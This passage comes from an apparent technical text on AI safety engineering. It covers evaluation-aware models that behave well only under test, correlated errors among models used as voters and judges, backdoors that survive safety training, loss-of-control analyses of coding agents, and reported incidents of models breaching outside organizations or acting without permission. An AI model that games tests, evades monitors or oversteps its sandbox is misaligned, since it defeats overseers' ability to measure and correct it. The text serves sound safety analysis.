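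How far old test results apply to a new version depends on how much has changed. An engineer who corrects one line of a conventional program can often show that the rest behaves as before. After retraining a network, developers can rerun the old test cases and look for answers that have become worse, but this catches damage only in the situations those cases cover.

### Models that recognize tests

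A tester can usually assume that a component responds to the content of a test and not to the fact that it is a test. This assumption failed even for conventional software when Volkswagen engineers wrote a program that detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced a diesel engine's emissions only under those conditions. A large language model may detect a test and behave differently without anyone programming it to, because it has learned from huge amounts of text, including text about testing AI, and an artificial scenario can contain clues that set it apart from ordinary use.

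In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published measurements of this effect. Over one experimental training run, statements that the model might be under evaluation became more frequent in its reasoning. A single run can show that training can increase such awareness, but not how common it is in other models.

Mentioning a test does not prove that the model behaves differently because of it. The measurement also misses cases where a model responds to signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning. Suppose that a model does something harmful in a share q of real cases, that it recognizes a share r of the tests, and that it always behaves well in those. The testers will then measure:

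measured rate = (1 − r) · q

If q is 1 in 100 and r is 1 in 5, they will measure 0.8 in 100, which is a tolerable error. But if the model recognizes every test, they will measure zero, however harmful the model is in use. Repeating the tests makes the measurement more precise without bringing it closer to q. A long series of passes could even raise suspicion. In Salako and Zhao's calculation, it suggested that the tests were all alike.

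Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognize by drawing its cases from records of real use. They can also compare the model's behavior in cases where its reasoning mentions a test with its behavior in similar cases where it does not. A large difference would show that the measured rate is too low. A small difference would be weaker evidence that the rate is accurate, because the model may also have recognized tests that its reasoning does not mention.

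## Redundancy among learned components

Testing can rarely show that a learned component almost never fails, so developers back it up with others. They can give several models the same question and choose an answer by vote. They can use one model to check another, for example by grading its answers. They can also stack safeguards so that each catches some of what the others miss, which is called defense in depth.

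Like tripled hardware, these arrangements depend on the parts failing on different occasions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10. All ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always fail on the same occasions, which is no better than a single safeguard.

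### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models usually give the same answer because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures shared mistakes by taking only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counting how often their answers matched.

Published answers from two leaderboards show how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

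Models matched more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. On HuggingFace, each factor raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, other things being equal. Accurate models also matched more often, even when they had different makers and architectures. One Helm pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

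The newest models in the study date from late 2024. If more accurate models still share more of their mistakes, today's models share more than those did. However, accurate models may give the same wrong answers partly because the few questions they still miss each have one especially plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth than others.

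In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) measured how shared mistakes affect a majority vote. They gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to 2024 models such as Command R. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

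Majority voting helped in the tests that Manrique and colleagues report, although they conclude that it does not. The 15 models averaged 74.6 per cent, and the vote scored nearly ten points higher than that, beating 11 of them. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. A user who already knew which model was best, however, had no reason to ask the others.

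### The effective number of votes

Suppose that N models estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation r. The error of their average then has the variance:

σ² · (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

With independent models it would be σ²/N. The group is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent models:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

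As N grows, this approaches 1/r. Extra models reduce only the part of the error they do not share, as with the beta factor for hardware.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured r for rough numerical estimates, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models and measured each error in powers of ten. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.591. For 30 such models:

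N_eff = 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) = 30 / 18.14 ≈ 1.65

Even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only 1.69 independent answers. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so asking one model 30 times is equivalent to getting 1.10 independent answers. In practice, averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent. If the errors on each question had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

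The 15 models were small ones that anyone can download. They had 3 to 72 billion weights, and 11 had fewer than 15 billion. Fortuna and Bertalanič also switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Their figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

The correlation was even higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by their makers, to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

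The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than it seems. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose that half of all events happen, and that two people each toss a coin to decide whether to forecast 40 or 60 per cent. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96, even though they share no beliefs. A correlation of 0.77 does mean that averaging the three models gains little, but part of it reflects how unpredictable the events were. The comparison with people would be fair only if someone had measured their errors in the same way on the same questions.

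### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies to a plain average of equally accurate models in which every pair has the same correlation. It also doesn't account for constant error. If every model's estimate is ten times too high on every question, r stays the same and averaging doesn't remove the error.

For votes, the formula is only a rough guide. According to *Odds Law* (2026), it correctly describes how much the share of right votes varies from question to question, but this does not determine how often the majority is wrong. In both of the following cases, each model gets 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong and r is 0.25, so the formula gives at most four effective votes:

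| | Easier questions | Harder questions | Errors of a very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Half of all questions; no model is ever wrong | Half; each model is wrong 40% of the time | None |
| Case B | Four-fifths; each model is wrong 10% of the time | One-fifth; each model is wrong 60% of the time | 20% |

In case A, the right answer always gets a majority if enough models vote. In case B, the majority is wrong on every harder question, so the vote is no better than a single model. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) states the general rule: as the number of models grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of questions on which each model is more likely to be wrong than right.

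Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas the pairwise correlations implied only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. Neither a vote nor a program that picks the most suitable model for each problem could have solved those 17, because no model had the right answer. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain, and Chen gives a range of 3.0 to 8.1 per cent.

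### Models that check other models

Human grading is slow, so developers often have one model judge another's answers. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted every wrong answer it shared with them. For example, if both models are wrong on 10 questions in 100 and their wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time, the judge accepts 6 wrong answers. If each question had four options and the wrong answers matched only by chance, it would accept about 3. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

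Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items (5.1 per cent), whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51 independent judges, even when they all agreed.

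When all nine judges agreed, they were right at least 85 per cent of the time (290 of 341 items). But someone who assumed that the judges were independent would have considered a unanimous verdict almost certain to be right.

Letting models discuss their answers can make agreement even less informative. Fortuna and Bertalanič put copies of the same model in teams, showed each copy the others' answers, and let it revise its own. After two rounds, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93 per cent, but the part of the error that all the copies shared had hardly changed. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much. Fortuna and Bertalanič drew no conclusion about debate between different models, because their software had misread some of the answers it passed on.

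### Where shared errors come from

Spiro suggests three reasons why models from different companies make similar errors. They learn from much the same internet text, they use the same basic architecture (the transformer), and their makers train them further on human ratings, which may reward the same habits. Spiro did not try to separate these causes. Some questions are also harder for every system, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs.

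An error in the answer key looks the same as a mistake that every model shares. To look for such errors, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of the 529 questions, those on which the models largely agreed with one another but differed from the key by a factor of more than about 30. Four of the 29 had a value that someone could look up, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 reduced the models' average shared error by only 5.3 per cent, so the key was not the main source of that error.

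The legal benchmark had similar problems. Two of its ten hardest questions asked about a government resolution that the models had not received, and another offered the answer "thirty percent (10%)". Researchers need to read the questions that every model fails before they attribute the failures to the models.

The choice of measure can also mislead. Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They inferred that shared ability matters more than a shared maker. But they counted right answers as well as wrong ones, so the most accurate models would have been grouped together even if their mistakes had been unrelated.

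Statistical comparisons like Kim and colleagues' can estimate how much a shared company or architecture adds, but they can't fully separate the causes, because a company's models usually share training text, architecture and training methods. Researchers could separate them experimentally by training several small models with the same architecture on separate collections of text, and several with different architectures on the same text. Comparing models before and after the training on human ratings would show what that stage adds. Results from small models might not carry over to large ones, but training large models for this would be very expensive.

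### Which kinds of diversity help

Combining models can help even when their errors are strongly correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges, built from different models and prompts, that checked product information for online shops. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed each of its members. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, five judges from one family are equivalent to 1.6 independent votes and five from different families to 2.1, so using a new model family adds more independence than using a new prompt.

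More randomness does not have the same effect. Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how much their answers vary. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0, the spread of answers more than quadrupled, but the answers still centred on the same wrong value, and the error of a team of ten changed by about 1 per cent at most.

A team of five different models with similar accuracy had a 6.6 per cent smaller error than teams of copies of each one. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Chen likewise found that a diverse group beats repeated answers from one model when their quality is equal, but that combining models rarely beats the best one. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), adding a small model's answers to a stronger model's gave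 lower accuracy than a vote among the stronger model's answers alone. Developers should therefore look for models that are about equally good before looking for ones that differ.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a finer measure of how models differ than which company made them. Tieman and Markou had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts many times, then compressed the answers with an ordinary file compressor. If two models arrange their text in similar patterns, their answers take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten other benchmarks, using a score that is zero when two models fail together only as often as chance predicts. The score fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns to 0.086 for the least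 similar. It barely changed when the pairs were sorted by how much their answers differed in meaning (0.141 and 0.139).

This is useful because a customer can run the comparison without access to a model's weights or training data. But Tieman and Markou only observed pairs of existing models and did not test whether a group chosen this way votes better.

Developers can also get more from imperfectly diverse components by treating disagreement between them as a warning, as Airbus does with its paired flight computers. In the legal benchmark, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. A unanimous answer was therefore right at least 95 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the majority answer. A law firm could accept the unanimous answers and send the rest to a lawyer, but the lawyer would still have to handle about two-thirds of the questions.

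### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Alignment techniques are methods for keeping AI systems from causing harm. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe defense in depth as part of their approach to safety, which raises the question of whether the layers fail separately. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques:

- training a model on human ratings of its answers
- training it on ratings from another AI system
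- having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge
- using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model
- having a human split a hard task among weaker models, then training a model on the combined result
- finding and changing the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty
- building a system that only explains and predicts and does not pursue goals

Dung and Mai then asked which of seven general conditions could cause each technique to fail. One is that developers are unwilling to accept the drawbacks of a safe system, such as worse performance. Another is that AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly, beyond the level at which a technique works. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, with notable differences.

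There is some experimental evidence that training techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of a model with a hidden backdoor, which made it behave badly whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. Training on human ratings, on examples of good behavior or on deliberately difficult inputs did not reliably remove the backdoor, even in combination. This is one study of one kind of fault, so it doesn't show how often such techniques fail together in general.

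Dung and Mai's own analysis is theoretical and contains no measured correlations. They count a condition as shared if each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under it, which does not mean that all of them will. Suppose that each of ten safeguards fails 1 time in 10 overall, but that a shared condition, present in a tenth of all cases, raises this to 1 time in 2. If the safeguards are otherwise independent, all ten fail together about 1 time in 10,000:

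0.1 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

That is a million times as often as the calculation for independent safeguards predicts, but a thousandth as often as a single safeguard fails. To tell which figure is closer to the truth for real techniques, researchers would have to apply several to the same models and record which cases get past each one.

The techniques that are easiest to combine may also be the most alike. According to Dung and Mai, four of the seven fit together well in how companies now build models: both kinds of training on ratings, supervision by a weaker trainer, and changes to a network's internal patterns. These usually start from a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of text, so a flaw from that stage could affect all four.

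Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in different conditions, even if those techniques fail more often. Suppose a developer's first safeguard fails 1 time in 100. Adding a second that also fails 1 time in 100, but always on the same occasions, leaves the risk of both failing at 1 in 100. A second that fails 1 time in 5, independently of the first, reduces that risk to 1 in 500.

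## Hazard analysis and safety cases for general-purpose AI systems

Developers of a general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that writes and runs code, can't list everything people will use it for. They also can't leave its safety to software alone, because someone has to decide what the model may access, read the alerts and stop it if necessary. Tests of the model don't cover these people, but STPA treats them as controllers like any other. Several researchers have therefore tried system-theoretic methods on the companies that build such systems.

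### A coding agent inside its developer's company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyzed a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to change the company's own code. They modeled the company on what OpenAI, Anthropic and others publish about their safeguards. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

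Some researchers set aside fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP before starting their analysis of general-purpose AI. In their view, fault trees trace an accident to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, but people may lose control of an AI system gradually, without any such event. They consider FMEA less suited to harm that comes from interactions, and they argue that HAZOP assumes a process with a clear intended behavior and no opponent.

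A fault tree can include a command given at the wrong moment, as in Vesely and colleagues' drawbridge example, so the objection that fault trees cover only failed parts is too strong. The objection that they handle gradual change poorly is better. A basic event in a fault tree either happens or doesn't, so the analyst has no good way to represent code review that gets slightly worse every month.

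Carlucci and colleagues used three other methods. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is a counterpart of STPA for a system that exists only as a description of how people intend to run it. They used STPA to identify the dangerous commands. FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) traces how everyday variation in people's work can combine to cause an accident even when every step stays within its normal range.

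### Duties without a named owner

AI companies do not publish the kind of description that STECA needs, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, reports on particular models, and laws. It has 15 controllers: five AI systems, four pieces of infrastructure and six human roles. They found about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent, or where a control might be too slow or too small for its task. The public documents were fairly detailed on monitoring and much less so on who is in charge:

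| What the public documents describe | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| Access controls, lists of permitted commands, automatic code tests and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) | Who writes and updates the rules that these enforce |
| A person who can expand a model's deployment before a full audit | A person with the matching power to contract it |
| Assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a model | Who does each of these |

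An STPA analyst can't examine what a controller knows if nobody can identify the controller. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have such controllers without naming them in public documents. But a California law requires developers to assess catastrophic risk, so outsiders should be able to check who does the assessment.

A named owner may still fail to act. Two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously. If the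 report is right, the feedback reached people who could have acted on it, but they put the schedule first, much as Rasmussen described.

### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the company to three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. One of the unsafe control actions they found is that the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. This can happen because the decision procedure is slow or because the alert is waiting in a queue. In both scenarios every part works. The command helps only if:

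time to alert + time to decide + time to stop < time until harm

OpenAI has published targets for all three delays. In August 2026 it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. By November OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

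If each step takes the maximum time allowed, an agent keeps working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. At one action every ten seconds, it takes more than 360 actions in that time. The 35-second shutdown accounts for only about 1 per cent of the delay, so a faster off switch would hardly help. Engineers would gain far more by speeding up the alert and the decision, or by making the agent wait for approval before any irreversible action.

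### Controls that weaken together

For the FRAM analysis, Carlucci and colleagues assumed that all the controls worked as designed and looked for ways they could still weaken over time. They found that the company's policies mattered most, because these shape all four of the developer's instructions, the agent's permissions, the code review and the monitoring. Over months, staff grant exceptions, delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and send more and more code to the same number of reviewers. These changes are all reasonable, but they each reduce the margin of safety.

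Suppose a developer, a monitor and a reviewer each miss 1 harmful change in 10. If they miss changes independently, 1 in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same pressure to work faster doubles each miss rate to 1 in 5, 8 in 1,000 get through, which is eight times as many, even though no single control looks much worse. The last section traced correlated failures to similarities between models. Here the common cause is the company's policies, so using a different model as the monitor would not remove it.

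Carlucci and colleagues describe three other patterns. A new model can replace the old one overnight, while the monitoring is still suited to the old one. People gradually come to judge the agent's later work against code and tests it wrote earlier. And because the agent submits an explanation with its code, even a careful reviewer with plenty of time may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

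These patterns are plausible, but nobody has confirmed that they occur. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had to rely on published accounts of how people are supposed to work. They also had to override FRAM's assumption that technology varies little, because an AI agent's behavior varies more than a pump's. They used a language model to generate some of the scenarios and patterns, so they describe the results as candidates and say that other analysts would plausibly have produced a different set. They did not rank the results because they had no frequency data.

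They conclude that all three methods found problems that tests of the model alone would have missed. This is convincing, because testing a model cannot show who has the authority to pause it. However, nobody checked whether the same analysts would have found less with FMEA or a fault tree.

### What STPA takes for granted

A broader attempt is *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025). Because STAMP treats safety as a control problem, Barrett and colleagues see loss of control over AI as a case of a problem safety engineers already study. They provide prompts for finding its causes in each part of a control loop. They also point out that an AI system can be both a controller and the thing being controlled, as when a coding agent controls the code and staff control the agent.

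Their prompts cover one simple kind of control loop. They leave to future work any system with several AI agents, with a controller that is part human and part AI, with no single controller, or with an AI that modifies its own training. Some such systems are already in use. The company that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed lets parallel agents share code and findings, and its human reviewers work from an AI reviewer's comments. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach would work for an AI with abilities far beyond today's.

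An STPA analyst has to name the controllers. This was easy for Mars Polar Lander, since only the flight software could stop the engines. But a coding agent that writes the tests for its own later work helps decide which code the company accepts, although nobody gave it that authority. The analyst can add this influence to the control structure after noticing it, but the agent may gain another kind of influence a month later.

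The analyst also has to know what each command does. Closing a fuel valve stops an engine, and engineers can measure how reliably. The effect of an instruction to a language model depends on the model's training and can change with each release. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model was less honest about what it had done and would push ahead without asking the user's permission, compared with its predecessor. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this explanation from a Wall Street Journal report. The same instruction to ask first would presumably have restrained the newer model less than its predecessor.

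One constraint for the lander, the height at which the engines could safely stop, followed from gravity and the strength of the legs. One of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints is that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. This is sensible, but capabilities and safeguards have no common unit, and engineers can judge the model only by tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. The company discovered the failures during limited internal use and paused access.

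A system that plans and has learned how people supervise AI causes a deeper problem. The lander's leg sensor gave a misleading signal, but the signal did not depend on what the software would do with it. A model, by contrast, might recognize a test or choose its actions partly by predicting what its overseers will notice. An analyst can record this as a loss scenario, "monitoring shows nothing because the model expects to be watched". But the four kinds of unsafe control action don't help the analyst work out what such a model would do, and FRAM assumes that everyone involved is doing their best. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their findings apply to today's systems whether or not any model schemes.

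Frequent releases are easier to deal with. Google's engineers say an STPA takes weeks, and OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready to consider within a month. But when a model changes, analysts need to redo only the scenarios that depend on how it behaves. The findings about who can pause the model, and how long that takes, remain valid.

### Test environments connected to real organizations

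In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the test environments were misconfigured, and the earliest test was in April. Anthropic had believed the environments were isolated. An environment with an open connection from the start has no barrier to break, so DT Next's word "escaped" wrongly suggests that one gave way.

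An analyst doing an FMEA would have listed the parts of the test environment, including whatever was supposed to cut it off from the internet, and could easily have included a row for "does not block outside connections". The effect of that failure would have been harder to identify. An analyst who assumed that a working model attacks only its practice targets would have written "none" in the effect column, the same entry as for the interlock of the nursing-home bath.

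A fault tree would have started from "model attacks a real organization", with an AND gate joining "model attacks an outside machine" and "environment can reach outside machines". Suppose 1 environment in 200 has such a connection. This kind of test requires the model to attack, so if it takes every machine it can reach for a practice target, the attack is close to certain and the risk is about 1 in 200. An analyst who regarded the attack as a rare malfunction, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, would calculate a risk of 1 in 200,000. When the attack is treated as nearly certain, the fault tree shows that the risk depends almost entirely on the isolation. Repeating the test makes no difference, because the connection is a design fault.

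With STPA, the analyst would have started from the command to begin a test, which is unsafe if the environment can reach outside machines. Why might someone give it anyway? Because they think the environment is isolated. The analyst then has to find out where that information comes from. A configuration file or a colleague's assurance describes only what somebody intended, like the valve light at Three Mile Island. The resulting constraint might be:

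> Nobody may start an attack test until a check from inside the environment has confirmed that the environment cannot reach any outside machine. The test must stop if an outside machine becomes reachable.

This is easy to write after the event, and a careful engineer with a fault tree could have arrived at the same check. STPA's advantage is again that the procedure includes the question about feedback. The analyst would still not know how many environments were misconfigured without someone checking them.

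OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the attack on Hugging Face. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxes alone and continuously tests whether its strongest models can escape them. These tests check the isolation directly, although they can't prove that no way out exists.

### Putting a probability on loss of control

Some researchers would rather adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the approach that Rasmussen's team used for nuclear reactors. The analyst divides a route to disaster into steps, estimates the probability of each and combines them. Carlucci and colleagues cite work by SaferAI, a risk-management organization, on criminals who use AI for cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, analysts can draw on security experts' standard list of the steps in an attack and on decades of records.

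Carlucci and colleagues argue that the method fails at every stage when applied to loss of control. There is no accepted list of the steps leading to it. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there is no past rate, and tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are still immature. Under the rule for failure-free tests, four years without a catastrophe would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below three catastrophes every four years. Estimating the steps separately doesn't solve the problem, because if experts can say only that each of four steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the combined probability lies anywhere between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000.

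The approach still assumes that past frequencies apply to the future. If the analyst simply multiplies the probabilities of the steps, it also assumes that the steps are independent. It does require people to state their estimates, so others can dispute them. It could also be useful for parts of the problem that people can count, such as how often a reviewer misses a planted error, but the resulting figure would apply only to that part of the system, not to the risk of catastrophe.

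### Capability thresholds

Most large AI developers have instead adopted policies that require specific safeguards when a model reaches a given level of ability. METR, an organization that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development.

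An advantage of thresholds is that a company commits to them before it has a finished model to sell. They can also affect development. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model because the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

But a threshold policy keeps much of the old assumption that a system is safe if its parts are. It treats danger mainly as a property of the model that engineers can measure in isolation, like the strength of a valve. In the Anthropic case, the company was testing the models for the dangerous ability in question, and the mistake was in the connection to the outside. A capability score would not reveal a gradual weakening of a company's controls either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned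 about advanced AI, says in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that none of the frameworks it examined states how much remaining risk is acceptable, and that most neglect threats nobody yet understands.

It is also unclear what to measure. OpenAI's leaders later proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They favor basing these limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two systems with the same score could therefore differ greatly in their abilities.

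### Safety cases before training

A developer must argue in a safety case that the whole system is safe, and can include the people and procedures around the model. The argument covers deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), so an argument that holds for an isolated test environment does not show that the system is safe in an environment with an open connection.

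In 2024, researchers began to work out what safety cases for advanced AI might look like. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described four kinds of argument, the simplest being that a system is completely unable to cause a catastrophe. Developers can no longer make that argument as models improve. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases and said that a full one should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, which brings back the difficulties of probabilistic assessment.

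In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Its long-term aim is full safety cases, but it admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model.

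The fullest account of the procedure is *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. After the training team writes its safety case, a colleague from outside the team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it, which the team must answer. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Staff must also have a plan for pausing every affected run when a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

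These rules fill some of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found three months earlier. They name people who can stop a training run, and the automatic pause removes one source of delay. People who want to show that a machine is safe tend not to look hard for reasons why it isn't, as AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 illustrates, and the written dissent is a good answer to that weakness. By November, OpenAI said it had begun using safety cases.

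A safety case still depends on its authors' list of what could go wrong. The blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but worries about this reliance on listing risks, and doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. STPA could make the list longer and more systematic, but not complete.

Outside assessors may help. OpenAI has engaged four organizations to examine its models and safeguards. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by thezvi, Apollo Research will examine the claims that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not bring out this behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

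The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose monitors have watched 10,000 sessions and seen no attempt. If they catch every attempt, this supports an attempt rate below 3 in 10,000 sessions with 95 per cent confidence. If they catch only 1 attempt in 10, the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. An assessor who counted the two claims as separate pieces of evidence would be too confident in both.
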